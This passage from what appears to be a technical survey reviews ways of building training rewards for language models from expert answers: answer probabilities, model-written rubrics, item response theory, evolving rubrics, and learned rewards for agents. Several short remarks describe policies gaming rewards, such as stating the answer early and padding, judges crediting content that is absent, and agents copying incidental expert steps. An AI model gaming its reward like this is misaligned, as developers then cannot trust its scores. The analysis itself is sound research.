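*RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the average is 0.60, while the product is only 0.008. One unlikely token therefore no longer brings the reward close to zero, which makes longer answers usable. But the deciding token still has little effect on the reward. In the treatment plan, raising its probability from 20% to 90% would change the average by only 0.007.

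### An independent test

Cai and colleagues used this kind of reward as a baseline for RARO, their critic-based method. They tried the log-probability and the perplexity of the expert's answer as rewards and reported whichever did better. They also tested rationalization, in which the model writes a justification for each expert answer and is then trained on both with SFT. Countdown and DeepMath figures are accuracy in percent, and GPT-5 scored the poems from 0 to 100.

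| Task | Policy size (parameters) | Before training | SFT | Rationalization | Answer probability | RARO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 2.2 | 54.4 |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 41.3 |
| DeepMath | 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 57.5 |
| Poetry | 1.5 billion | 35.0 | 53.7 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 67.8 |
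| Poetry | 3 billion | 46.5 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 46.9 | 71.9 |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 54.0 | 65.4 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 77.3 |

On DeepMath, the answer-probability reward beat every other baseline without a verifier at all three model sizes. At 7 billion parameters it led by only 0.7 points, well within the standard deviation of 2 points. On Countdown it achieved nothing, and on poetry it improved the score by at most 1.4 points.

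Cai and colleagues suggest that the untrained model couldn't produce informative probabilities for Countdown. This fits the difference between the two mathematical tasks, because the model solved 30% of DeepMath problems before training but only 2% of Countdown puzzles. If no trace comes near a solution, the expert's expression is one of many candidates, and its probability varies for reasons unrelated to the reasoning.

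But rare successes can't be the whole explanation, because training with a verifier started from the same model and reached 57.7%. At a 2% success rate, about 28% of groups of 16 traces contain a solution, which was evidently enough for training with a verifier to work. The form of the answers may also matter. Given 20, 45, 10 and 23, the expert might write (45 − 23) + (20/10). A trace that finds 45 − (23 − 20/10) has also solved the puzzle, but the model will then give its own version a high probability, so the expert's may stay improbable.

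A poem has no short answer, and even an excellent plan for a poem about a father leaving can be almost no help in predicting which words the poet chose. SFT did much better on poems, probably because it trains the writing directly.

### Reasoning that gives the answer away

A trace can also raise the answer's probability by stating the answer in its first line and padding the rest. The policy never sees the expert's answer during training, so it can only do this when it can already guess the answer. A verifier has the same weakness with short answers, since it also rewards lucky guesses. A developer could test for this by deleting every mention of the final answer from a trace and measuring the probability again. If the probability barely falls, the other steps support the answer.

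When the model under training also computes the reward, it can learn to give the right answer regardless of the reasoning in its trace. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Under the simpler form of Tang and colleagues' method, the supervised term still pushes the model at full weight to write 6, which trains it to ignore its own reasoning. If the model gives 6 a probability of 2% after that trace, VeriFree reduces the weight to 0.02.

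JEPO's grouped version has a similar safeguard, because each trace's weight is its share of the group's total probability. If another trace gives the answer a probability of 90%, the faulty trace gets about 2% of the weight. If all the traces are equally bad, they get equal weight and the safeguard fails. Tang and colleagues also multiply the supervised term by 0.01 or less on short answers, but need a weight near 1 on long ones.

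Gurung and Lapata's frozen scorer rules this out because it can't learn to ignore the plan. The policy's prompt includes a synopsis of the next chapter, but copying it into the plan should earn little, because the scorer is also given the synopsis when it measures the baseline perplexity without the plan. Gurung and Lapata chose books published in 2024 or later to reduce the chance that the policy had memorised the text and could put it in the plan.

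A log-probability reward favours reasoning traces that leave the question open when the policy is unsure of the answer. Suppose the policy has narrowed the answer to three equally likely candidates. If the trace commits to one, the expert's answer gets a probability of 98% when the guess is right and 1% when it is wrong. If the trace lists all three, the expert's answer gets about 33%. The average probability is about 33% either way, so VeriFree's reward favours neither. The average log-probability is −3.1 for committing and −1.1 for listing.

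The results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues fit this. On MATH, their Llama model trained with log-probability as the reward scored 43.3% when it always chose its most likely next token, but dropped to 34.7% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. The model trained with plain probability as the reward dropped less, from 44.2% to 41.4%.

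## Rubrics written from expert reference answers

The probability of an expert's answer depends on its exact wording. A rubric instead lists the requirements an answer to one prompt should meet, as weighted criteria such as "recommends a safe first dose". A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had language models write rubrics from reference answers, then used the scores as rewards to train policies.

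### From a reference answer to a score

The rubric writer receives a question and its reference answer. Its prompt asks for 7 to 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up, each in one of four categories. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks that a response must include, Important ones cover key reasoning and completeness, Optional ones cover helpful extras, and Pitfalls cover common mistakes on that question. The prompt describes the reference as ideal but not exhaustive and tells the writer to use it only as guidance. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

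The simpler way to turn the verdicts into a reward is a weighted sum. With w for a criterion's weight and c equal to 1 if the response y meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues weight rubric criteria by category: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. A response earns a Pitfall's points by avoiding the mistake. A rubric with the single criterion "matches the known answer" gives the same reward as a verifier.

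The other way is an overall rating. The judge reads the response and the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. GRPO needed 16 responses per question, so the overall rating took 16 judgments per question, while the weighted sum took about 120.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The question gives his pH (7.05), carbon dioxide pressure (15 mmHg), bicarbonate (5 mEq/L) and base deficit (40 mEq/L), which measures how much base his blood lacks. The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 mEq. It then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction could harm him.

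The table applies the rubric to the reference answer and two invented ones. In the first invented answer, a careful doctor notices that the numbers in the question are inconsistent, because a standard formula gives a base deficit of about 23, not 40, for a pH of 7.05 and a bicarbonate of 5. The doctor calculates a total of about 450 mEq, recommends 100 mEq, and wants another blood test before giving more. The second invented answer is to give the full 780 mEq within four hours.

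| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Reference | Questions the data | Gives the full dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 1.0 | Met | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Met | Unmet | Unmet |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | Met | Met | Unmet |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | Met | Unmet | Unmet |
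| Uses the weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate | 0.7 | Unmet | Met | Met |
| Notes that a base deficit of 40 calls for caution | 0.3 | Met | Unmet | Unmet |
| Mentions the risks of overcorrection (Pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | Met | Unmet |
| Score | | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

If a policy wrote three answers with these scores, GRPO would give them advantages of +1.18, +0.08 and −1.26. It would strongly discourage the dangerous answer, as it should, but barely reinforce the answer that caught the inconsistency.

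### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

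Two simpler rewards from the same judge served as baselines for the rubrics. In one, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without guidance. In the other, it rated each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Rubrics with an overall rating beat the unguided rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so 31% would raise a score of 25 to about 33. The advantage over comparison with the reference was small but consistent.

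The overall rating also beat the weighted sum, whose fixed weights Gunjal and colleagues say may be brittle. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it did not cover what each question needed.

The gain from rubrics depended on the judge. Across four judges, policies trained with rubrics scored 25.0% to 27.9%, and policies trained on unguided ratings scored 22.0% to 25.4%. The gain was largest, at 4.7 points, with the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and was 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Checking for a specific dose is probably easier for a weak judge than deciding whether a treatment plan is good.

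GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so a policy that had learned which responses this judge scores highly would do better in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its answers are easy to check, but choosing one of four options is very different from writing a treatment plan.

### With and without the reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that shows how much the reference contributes. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. HealthBench includes rubrics written by physicians, so they could compare these with model-written rubrics.

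| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge rates the response with no guidance | 23.9 |
| Judge compares the response with the reference | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with the reference | 35.9 |

Giving the reference answer to the rubric writer added 3.9 points. Turning the reference into a rubric also beat giving it directly to the judge, by 4.2 points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed comparison with the reference, but the rubric written without the reference scored only 0.3 points higher than that comparison, far too little to support their claim.

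The model-written rubrics did 1.1 points better than the physicians' rubrics, but that difference could easily come from chance. What appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. Both sets of rubrics also drew on the physicians' expertise, since the model wrote its rubrics from expert-approved answers. A cautious reading is that a language model with a good reference answer can replace a physician who writes rubrics, at least for training a small model.

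Gunjal and colleagues also tried six models as rubric writers without reference answers, and the resulting scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%. Size made little difference among the Qwen models, with 31.9% for the 7-billion-parameter writer and 32.7% for the 72-billion one. GPT-4o did best, coming within 1.7 points of the result with references. All of these writers are old, and a newer model may have enough medical knowledge to depend less on the reference. The reference should matter more for questions at the edge of a field, where the model hasn't been trained on the answer.

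The extra criteria helped, but the category labels and Pitfalls seem not to have. Training on Essential criteria alone scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the Pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that Pitfalls didn't help because it is hard for a model to predict what mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may be another reason. The Pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a failure ("Does not mention the risks..."), while one in a chemistry rubric states a requirement ("must not incorrectly assume..."), so marking a Pitfall as met can indicate either a fault or a merit. All Pitfalls were supposed to be phrased positively for training, but not all of the published examples are.

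In another test, judges compared 3,027 physician-approved answers with versions that o3 had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better answer, and rubrics written from references helped more than those written without them. This test is partly circular if the approved answers were also the references, because a rubric that requires 150 mEq will favour the answer it came from over a copy with the dose removed.

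### What gets lost between the answer and the rubric

A reference answer shows one acceptable response, so the rubric writer has to guess which of its features any good response would share. In the bicarbonate example, the writer made "about 150 mEq" Essential, although the reference presents that dose as "a prudent approach". If the expert had answered with 100 mEq, the Essential criterion would have been different, and answers recommending 150 mEq would have lost the points. With several experts' answers to the same question, the writer could see that experts agree on partial correction but choose different doses.

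Short references create a different problem, because most of the rubric can come from elsewhere. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and its reference answer is one sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria. Only one, which checks the direction of the difference, comes from that sentence. The others include the principle of polarity, the role of a solubility constant, and an example of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. Some repeat requirements from the question, along with its misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the rest reflect o3-mini's judgment of what makes a good explanation.

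With the category weights, the correct direction is worth 1.0 of 5.3 points, or 19% of the score. A response that gets the direction wrong, stating that boric acid dissolves better in benzene, could still score 0.81 if it met every other criterion, whereas a verifier would give it 0. So a reward nominally derived from expert work can depend mostly on the preferences of the model that wrote the rubric, and a policy trained on it would partly imitate that model.

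A judge then has to apply the criteria. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 819 yes-or-no verdicts about university chemistry answers that people had already graded. It agreed with the human graders 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% with five graded examples in its prompt. If a judge were right 78% of the time on each of seven criteria, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right for 18% of responses.

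Rao and Callison-Burch also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports against 931 criteria written by AI researchers. The two models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis but on only 14% to 15% of those that asked for a list or for depth, so criteria that require expert judgment are probably the noisiest part of the reward.

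In a small training run with expert-curated criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch raised a 4-billion-parameter model's validation score from 0.756 to 0.795. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while scores on some criteria about content and facts did not improve. When a different judge graded new responses, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance. Rao and Callison-Burch say that checking whether criteria measure what they are meant to measure is still an open problem.

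### Checking the rubric against the reference

The reference answer to the bicarbonate question scores 0.87 on its own rubric because it never mentions the patient's carbon dioxide or bicarbonate. A developer can catch such errors before training by grading the reference against the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RLR³, a method for training models to answer questions about images, and includes a similar check in the rubric writer's prompt. When the reference is trustworthy, the writer must confirm that it meets every essential criterion before finishing the rubric. If it fails one, that criterion is wrong or unnecessary.

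This check is only an instruction, so the writer may not follow it. It also wouldn't have caught the error in the bicarbonate rubric, because the criterion that the reference fails is Important, not Essential. And passing the check shows only that the rubric accepts one good answer, so a criterion can pass and still penalise a reasonable alternative, as the one requiring 150 mEq does.

RLR³ also has several frontier models each draft a rubric, then merges the drafts, keeping only the criteria that most of them include. This should remove opinions peculiar to one model, but not those that all the models share.

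The method also sets the whole reward to 0 if a response fails an essential criterion, so good explanations can't make up for a wrong answer. The response that got boric acid backwards would drop from 0.81 to 0, but the doctor's answer recommending 100 mEq would also drop, from 0.62 to 0. This rule helps when the rubric is correct but makes a faulty rubric more harmful, which is a good reason to check the criteria first.

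RLR³ replaces the judge's verdict with a program where possible. If a criterion asks for the time shown on a clock, a model extracts the time from the response without seeing the correct answer, and a program compares that time with the correct one. This makes it harder for the model to credit a response for an answer the response doesn't contain.

Yu, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of image questions and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks. RLR³ scored 77.7% to 78.2%, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for training on a verifier. They chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. The experiments compare the whole method with verifiable-reward training, so they don't isolate the effect of checking the reference. Most of these tasks also have answers that a program can check, so the results are little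 evidence of how well the method would work on essays or treatment plans.

### Learning how much each criterion counts

A weighted sum gives the same reward to any two responses with the same number of points. It also relies on weights that somebody chose before seeing any responses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems with a method from exam design. Item response theory treats a student's ability as an unknown number and estimates it from the pattern of right and wrong answers, taking into account how hard each question is.

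In their method, each response has an unknown quality z. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. The probability that a response meets criterion j is

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When z equals b, the probability is 50%. The reward is the value of z that best explains the verdicts, given a starting assumption that quality follows a normal distribution around 0.

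Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equal weights, difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and discriminations of 1, and that quality has a standard deviation of 1. One response meets the easy and medium criteria but fails the hard one. Another fails the easy criterion but meets the other two. The weighted sum is 0.67 for both, but their estimated qualities are 0.34 and 0.25, respectively, because failing a criterion that most responses meet is stronger evidence against a response than meeting the hard criterion is evidence for it.

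A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, so the method works on new rubrics. The network keeps learning from the judge's verdicts as the policy improves and criteria become easier. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the judge, the policy trained with this method met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. These figures come from one training run per setup. They also count every criterion equally, whereas the weighted-sum policy was trained on a reward that gives criteria different weights.

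The same model can also be used to choose which criteria to check. A criterion that every response will almost certainly meet gives little information, so the judge can skip it. Training with half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging. Since a large judge model can easily cost more than the small policy it trains, the savings may matter more in practice than the better scores.

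The method's main assumption is that all the criteria in a rubric measure one underlying quality. A criterion such as "warns about the patient's allergy" may have little to do with how well a response does on the others. The model would then give it a low discrimination, and therefore little weight, even though missing the allergy could kill the patient. Hand-set weights can protect such a criterion because they reflect its importance rather than how well it predicts the other verdicts. A developer could apply a strict rule to safety criteria and use estimated quality for the rest.

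### Revising rubrics during training

A rubric written once also becomes less useful as the policy improves. A criterion that all 16 responses to a question meet has no effect on their GRPO advantages. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore revises the rubric every time a question comes up. The policy answers multiple-choice questions about recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro listens to each recording and writes an initial rubric. During training, it compares eight of the policy's responses and proposes new criteria. The training program drops any criterion that all eight responses meet or all eight fail, and Gemini reweights the rest.

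The policy's reward combines the rubric score with a check of the final answer and a penalty for length, since longer reasoning tends to meet more criteria. On MMSU, a benchmark of spoken-language questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.9%, compared with 60.6% for the untrained model and 64.2% for the best competing model of similar size.

If the policy stops meeting a criterion that has been dropped from the rubric, it loses no reward until Gemini detects the fault and proposes the criterion again. Cai and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained their critic without old answers. Keeping the retired criteria and testing them occasionally would probably fix this with little extra computation.

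*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts instead from the problem that judges give credit for things a response never did. In one case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. To measure this problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the part that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

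In MetaRubric, the judge scores each criterion three times, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. If the stent response gets 1 for satisfaction but 0 because it doesn't contain a question about location, it earns 0 for that criterion.

Between stages of training, MetaRubric also revises the rubric, without training a new rubric generator. A language model rewrites one unclear criterion at a time, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric keeps the revision only if it brings the judge closer to a panel of reference judgments on held-out responses and another review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. It also groups criteria by severity and type, and gives more weight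 to groups that the policy fails more often than average. With a step size of 0.5, a group with a 60% failure rate gains about 10% in weight if the average failure rate is 40%. Limits on the changes keep a minor criterion from outweighing a vital one.

The table compares MetaRubric with training on a fixed judge, using ordinary GRPO and the best of three improved versions. The task is PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe answer to a question about a biomedical abstract.

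| Policy | GRPO (%) | Best improved GRPO (%) | MetaRubric (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

Fan and Yoon emphasise MetaRubric's gains of 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO, but its gains over the best alternative are only 0.2 to 1.8 points. With Qwen3-4B, one alternative scored slightly higher than MetaRubric on the difficult part of HealthBench, 13.3% to 13.0%. They trained each configuration only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. Removing parts of the method gives clearer support for revising the rubric. Qwen3-4B lost 3.2 points on HealthBench when the rubric's wording and weights were frozen, and 1.2 points without the evidence checks.

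### How rubrics differ from inverse reinforcement learning

Rubric writing and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) both infer from expert work what makes an output good. Adversarial IRL methods repeatedly compare expert outputs with the policy's, whereas a rubric writer reads a single expert answer once and writes down the criteria. Writing rubrics this way requires no policy outputs, so a developer can prepare and correct all of them before training starts.

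However, this procedure does not ensure that the expert's answer is optimal under the rubric. On the bicarbonate rubric, the expert's answer gets 0.87, while the same answer with the two missing blood values added gets 1. An IRL method would correct a reward that ranks the expert so low. Checking the reference against the rubric is a mild version of that correction that uses a pass/fail test instead of an optimisation.

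The ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified remains, since many rubrics fit the same answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this in Bayesian terms, as a probability distribution over the rubrics that might suit a prompt. In this view, Gunjal and colleagues' method picks a single rubric from the distribution without measuring uncertainty. The survey interprets the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to that one rubric. A developer could instead score responses against several independently written rubrics and distrust a reward that varies a lot between them, though this requires more judging.

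A critic rewards whatever separates the expert's text from the policy's, including shortcuts such as skipping routine algebra. A rubric writer can draw on what it learned before training, such as that a correct dose matters more than an expert's habit of leaving out steps, so its criteria are less likely to reward style by accident. But it can only use qualities that it can put into words. A rubric for a poem about a father leaving might require a specific memory and a consistent voice, and a dull poem could have both.

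Revising a rubric during training makes it depend on the policy's outputs again, so it behaves more like an adaptive critic. Shan and Shao warn that this can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift from their original meaning. It can also make the rubric less useful outside that training run. When Fan and Yoon trained a new copy of Qwen3-4B on the finished rubric from a MetaRubric run, it scored 9.0% on the difficult part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6% for ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. The finished rubric had adapted to the mistakes of a policy near the end of training, which differ from those of a new policy.

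## Rewards for agents learned from expert trajectories

The methods described so far score text that a policy writes without interruption. An agent, such as a model that books hotels on a website, writes an action, receives the environment's response and chooses its next action. This interaction makes it harder to learn a reward from expert work.

One difficulty is that part of an agent's trajectory comes from its environment. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) points out that an agent's action can have uncertain effects, unlike a step added to a mathematical solution, whose result is known. Looking several steps ahead by listing the possible futures is therefore impractical for agents.

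It may also be hard to tell at the end of a task whether the agent succeeded. For example, a booking site shows a confirmation page whether or not the dates are right. Benchmarks for computer-use agents often check the result with handwritten scripts, but Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, note that this approach doesn't scale well to new tasks.

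If the agent picks the wrong month in the third of 20 steps, a single score at the end penalises all 20. The agent will also reach pages that no expert visited, for instance because the expert's hotel has since sold out. The expert recordings don't show what to do there, but the agent can practise. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), methods that interact with the environment use this practice to limit how much errors accumulate.

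### A reward written as a difference of action values

Choudhury's InversePRM (inverse process reward model) learns from demonstrations alone. Like the adversarial critics in earlier sections, it learns a reward that is high for the expert's behaviour and low for the policy's. It compares transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The policy's transitions include those from every earlier version of the policy, which guards against the forgetting that Cai and colleagues saw without a replay buffer.

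A reward for one transition isn't enough to choose an action, because a good action may pay off only later. Reinforcement learning therefore uses action values. The value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The direct approach would be to learn a reward, estimate Q under it, improve the policy, and repeat all of this whenever the reward changes. Choudhury avoids the nested loops by writing the reward in terms of Q:

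$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}[Q(s',a')]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action that the current policy π takes there, and γ is the discount factor. The formula says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, rearranged to isolate the reward. The model learns only Q. Training passes the difference d = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) through the sigmoid function σ to get the probability that the transition came from the expert, and minimises

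$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log \sigma(d)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1 - \sigma(d))]$$

The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which is presumably a typo because it would reward misclassification. The policy is then trained to choose actions with high Q, with a KL penalty for drifting from its previous version.

Suppose a household agent has gone to the bedroom to look for a mug that is in the kitchen. No expert went to the bedroom or walked back from it, so walking back earns −0.5. From the kitchen, the agent can take the expert's next two steps, which earn +0.8 each. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of walking back is −0.5 + 0.72 + 0.65, or about 0.87. Searching three bedroom drawers at −0.5 each has a value of about −1.36. The agent therefore learns to go back, although no demonstration shows this.

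Choudhury tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The expert was an 8-billion-parameter model from his earlier work, trained on GPT-4o's feedback. It supplied 10,000 demonstrations for a 3-billion-parameter policy. The comparison method, AgentPRM, learns Q from the game's success signal and uses no demonstrations except those used to train its starting policy. The table gives results on 134 new games, with the number of wins calculated from the success rates.

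| Training | Success rate (%) | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on the demonstrations | 63.4 | 85 |
| AgentPRM, one round | 73.9 | 99 |
| InversePRM, one round | 82.8 | 111 |
| AgentPRM, two rounds | 85.8 | 115 |
| InversePRM, two rounds | 86.6 | 116 |
| AgentPRM, three rounds | 88.1 | 118 |
| The expert | 91.0 | 122 |

InversePRM's 31-game lead over SFT is large, and Choudhury attributes it to practice in the environment. Its lead over AgentPRM was 12 games after one round but only one game after two, so it learned faster but did not clearly end up better. Choudhury calls InversePRM more sample-efficient because AgentPRM used 70,000 runs. But elsewhere the paper gives 10,000 runs per round for what appear to be the same AgentPRM results, so it is unclear how many fewer runs InversePRM needed.

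The SFT policy did worst on games with two objects, winning 5 of 17, while InversePRM won 11 and the expert won 16. InversePRM still uses a success signal, because it keeps whichever version of the policy does best on validation games.

Choudhury tested InversePRM only on this benchmark. The paper's experiments on exploration and reward exploitation use only AgentPRM, which has the success signal. In one of them, taking half of the training states from the expert's runs raised success after the first round from 73.9% to 82%. InversePRM reached about the same level at that stage, so a developer who has both demonstrations and a success signal may not need to infer a reward. Prompting the policy to try different strategies raised success to 84%.

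Two further ideas are proposals without results. In one, a model that can see hidden information, such as where the mug is, suggests actions for the policy to try. In the other, the agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans with those predictions, so that it needs fewer real interactions.

### Reward functions as readable code

A developer can't easily find out why a neural reward model gave a run a high score. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) instead has a language model write the reward as a Python program. The language model takes a few expert trajectories and some bad ones as input, and writes programs that should score the expert's states high and all others low. A fitness score based on AIRL's classification objective measures how well each program does this.

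An evolutionary search then improves the programs. In each generation, the method picks some programs, favouring the fittest, and shows the language model their code and examples of states they scored wrongly. The model rewrites the code, and the method keeps only the fittest programs. The method can later train a policy on the best program to supply new bad examples, but Sapora and colleagues skipped that stage in their BabyAI and Android experiments.

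BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions. Sapora and colleagues used 20 of its levels, including three they designed so that the language model could not have seen them. A bot that solves the levels optimally provided the demonstrations. GRACE used eight per level, and Ho and Ermon's adversarial method used 2,000. The table shows the success rates of policies trained on each reward, next to that of a policy trained on the true reward.

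| Level | True reward (%) | GRACE (%) | Ho and Ermon's method (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the red ball | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| Open a door at a given location | 39 | 100 | 40 |
| Open the door matching the key (new) | 79 | 35 | 20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Sort balls into rooms by colour (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several levels together | 95 | 92 | 31 |

GRACE beat Ho and Ermon's method on 16 of the 20 levels and tied on the other four. It could also beat training on the true reward, probably because that reward arrives only on success, while GRACE's programs also reward progress. One published program gives a reward of 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target. Moving from four squares away to one raises the reward from 0.2 to 0.5.

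GRACE had an advantage in the comparison with Ho and Ermon's method, however, because its programs read the grid as numbers that give each object's type and colour, while the other method's reward model had to learn from pictures. Relative to the true reward, GRACE did worst on a new level, the one with the matching key. Its programs separated expert states from bad ones perfectly on every level, including in held-out data, so a perfect fitness score did not ensure a good policy.

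The Android experiment used recordings of people operating a phone's clock app, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of pausing and running a stopwatch. About 800 trajectories from other apps, such as the calculator, served as bad examples. Sapora and colleagues evolved a separate reward for each of three matching tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on them. They report learning curves but not final success rates.

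The published timer program gives a reward of 0.2 for being on the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more depending on how many leading digits are correct, and 100 for an exact match. For a five-minute timer, the digits are 5, 0 and 0, so typing the first one gives 0.2 + 0.7/3, or 0.43. According to a comment in the code, entering the exact digits counts as success even if the timer hasn't started. A user who wants the timer to run might disagree, and because the program is readable, a developer can notice that rule and change it before training.

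GRACE's code-based rewards worked less well on a simulated humanoid robot, whose state is a long array of numbers, and Sapora and colleagues say that programs are a poor fit for raw images.

### Necessary and incidental steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room in Lisbon from 14 to 16 May for under €150 a night. In all ten recordings of similar tasks, the expert searches, sorts the results by price, opens a room's cancellation policy, books that room and pays. Every room the expert booked happened to allow free cancellation, so it is unclear from the recordings whether opening the policy page was necessary.

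At least three rewards fit the recordings. One pays for any booking with the right dates and price. Another also requires free cancellation. The last requires the agent to have opened the policy page, whatever it says. All three give the expert full marks, but they score other behaviour differently:

| What the agent does | Dates and price | Plus free cancellation | Plus page opened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
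| Opens the page, books a cancellable room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the page, books a non-refundable room | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Skips the page, books a cancellable room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Skips the page, books a non-refundable room | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is a case of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell identified, and more recordings of the same kind would not resolve it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a standard approach that treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and looks for weights under which the learner's average feature counts match the expert's. If "opened the policy page" is a feature, matching the expert means opening the page on every booking, whether or not it matters.

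A critic would have the same effect. If the expert always opens the page and the policy opens it in 20% of its runs, the expert takes this step five times as often, and an ideal critic that scores the step alone gives it 0.83. The policy can earn this score by opening the page and ignoring it. That wastes a few seconds, but copying an expert's habit of ticking "save my card details" would be worse.

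People look at things they don't need, so an expert who cares only about dates and price might still open the page. If the expert were perfectly efficient and every step had a small penalty, opening it would be evidence for one of the other rewards. An expert's needs can also differ from the agent's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for an agent with different capabilities. A person sorts by price to avoid reading 80 results, while an agent that receives the whole list as text may not need to sort it.

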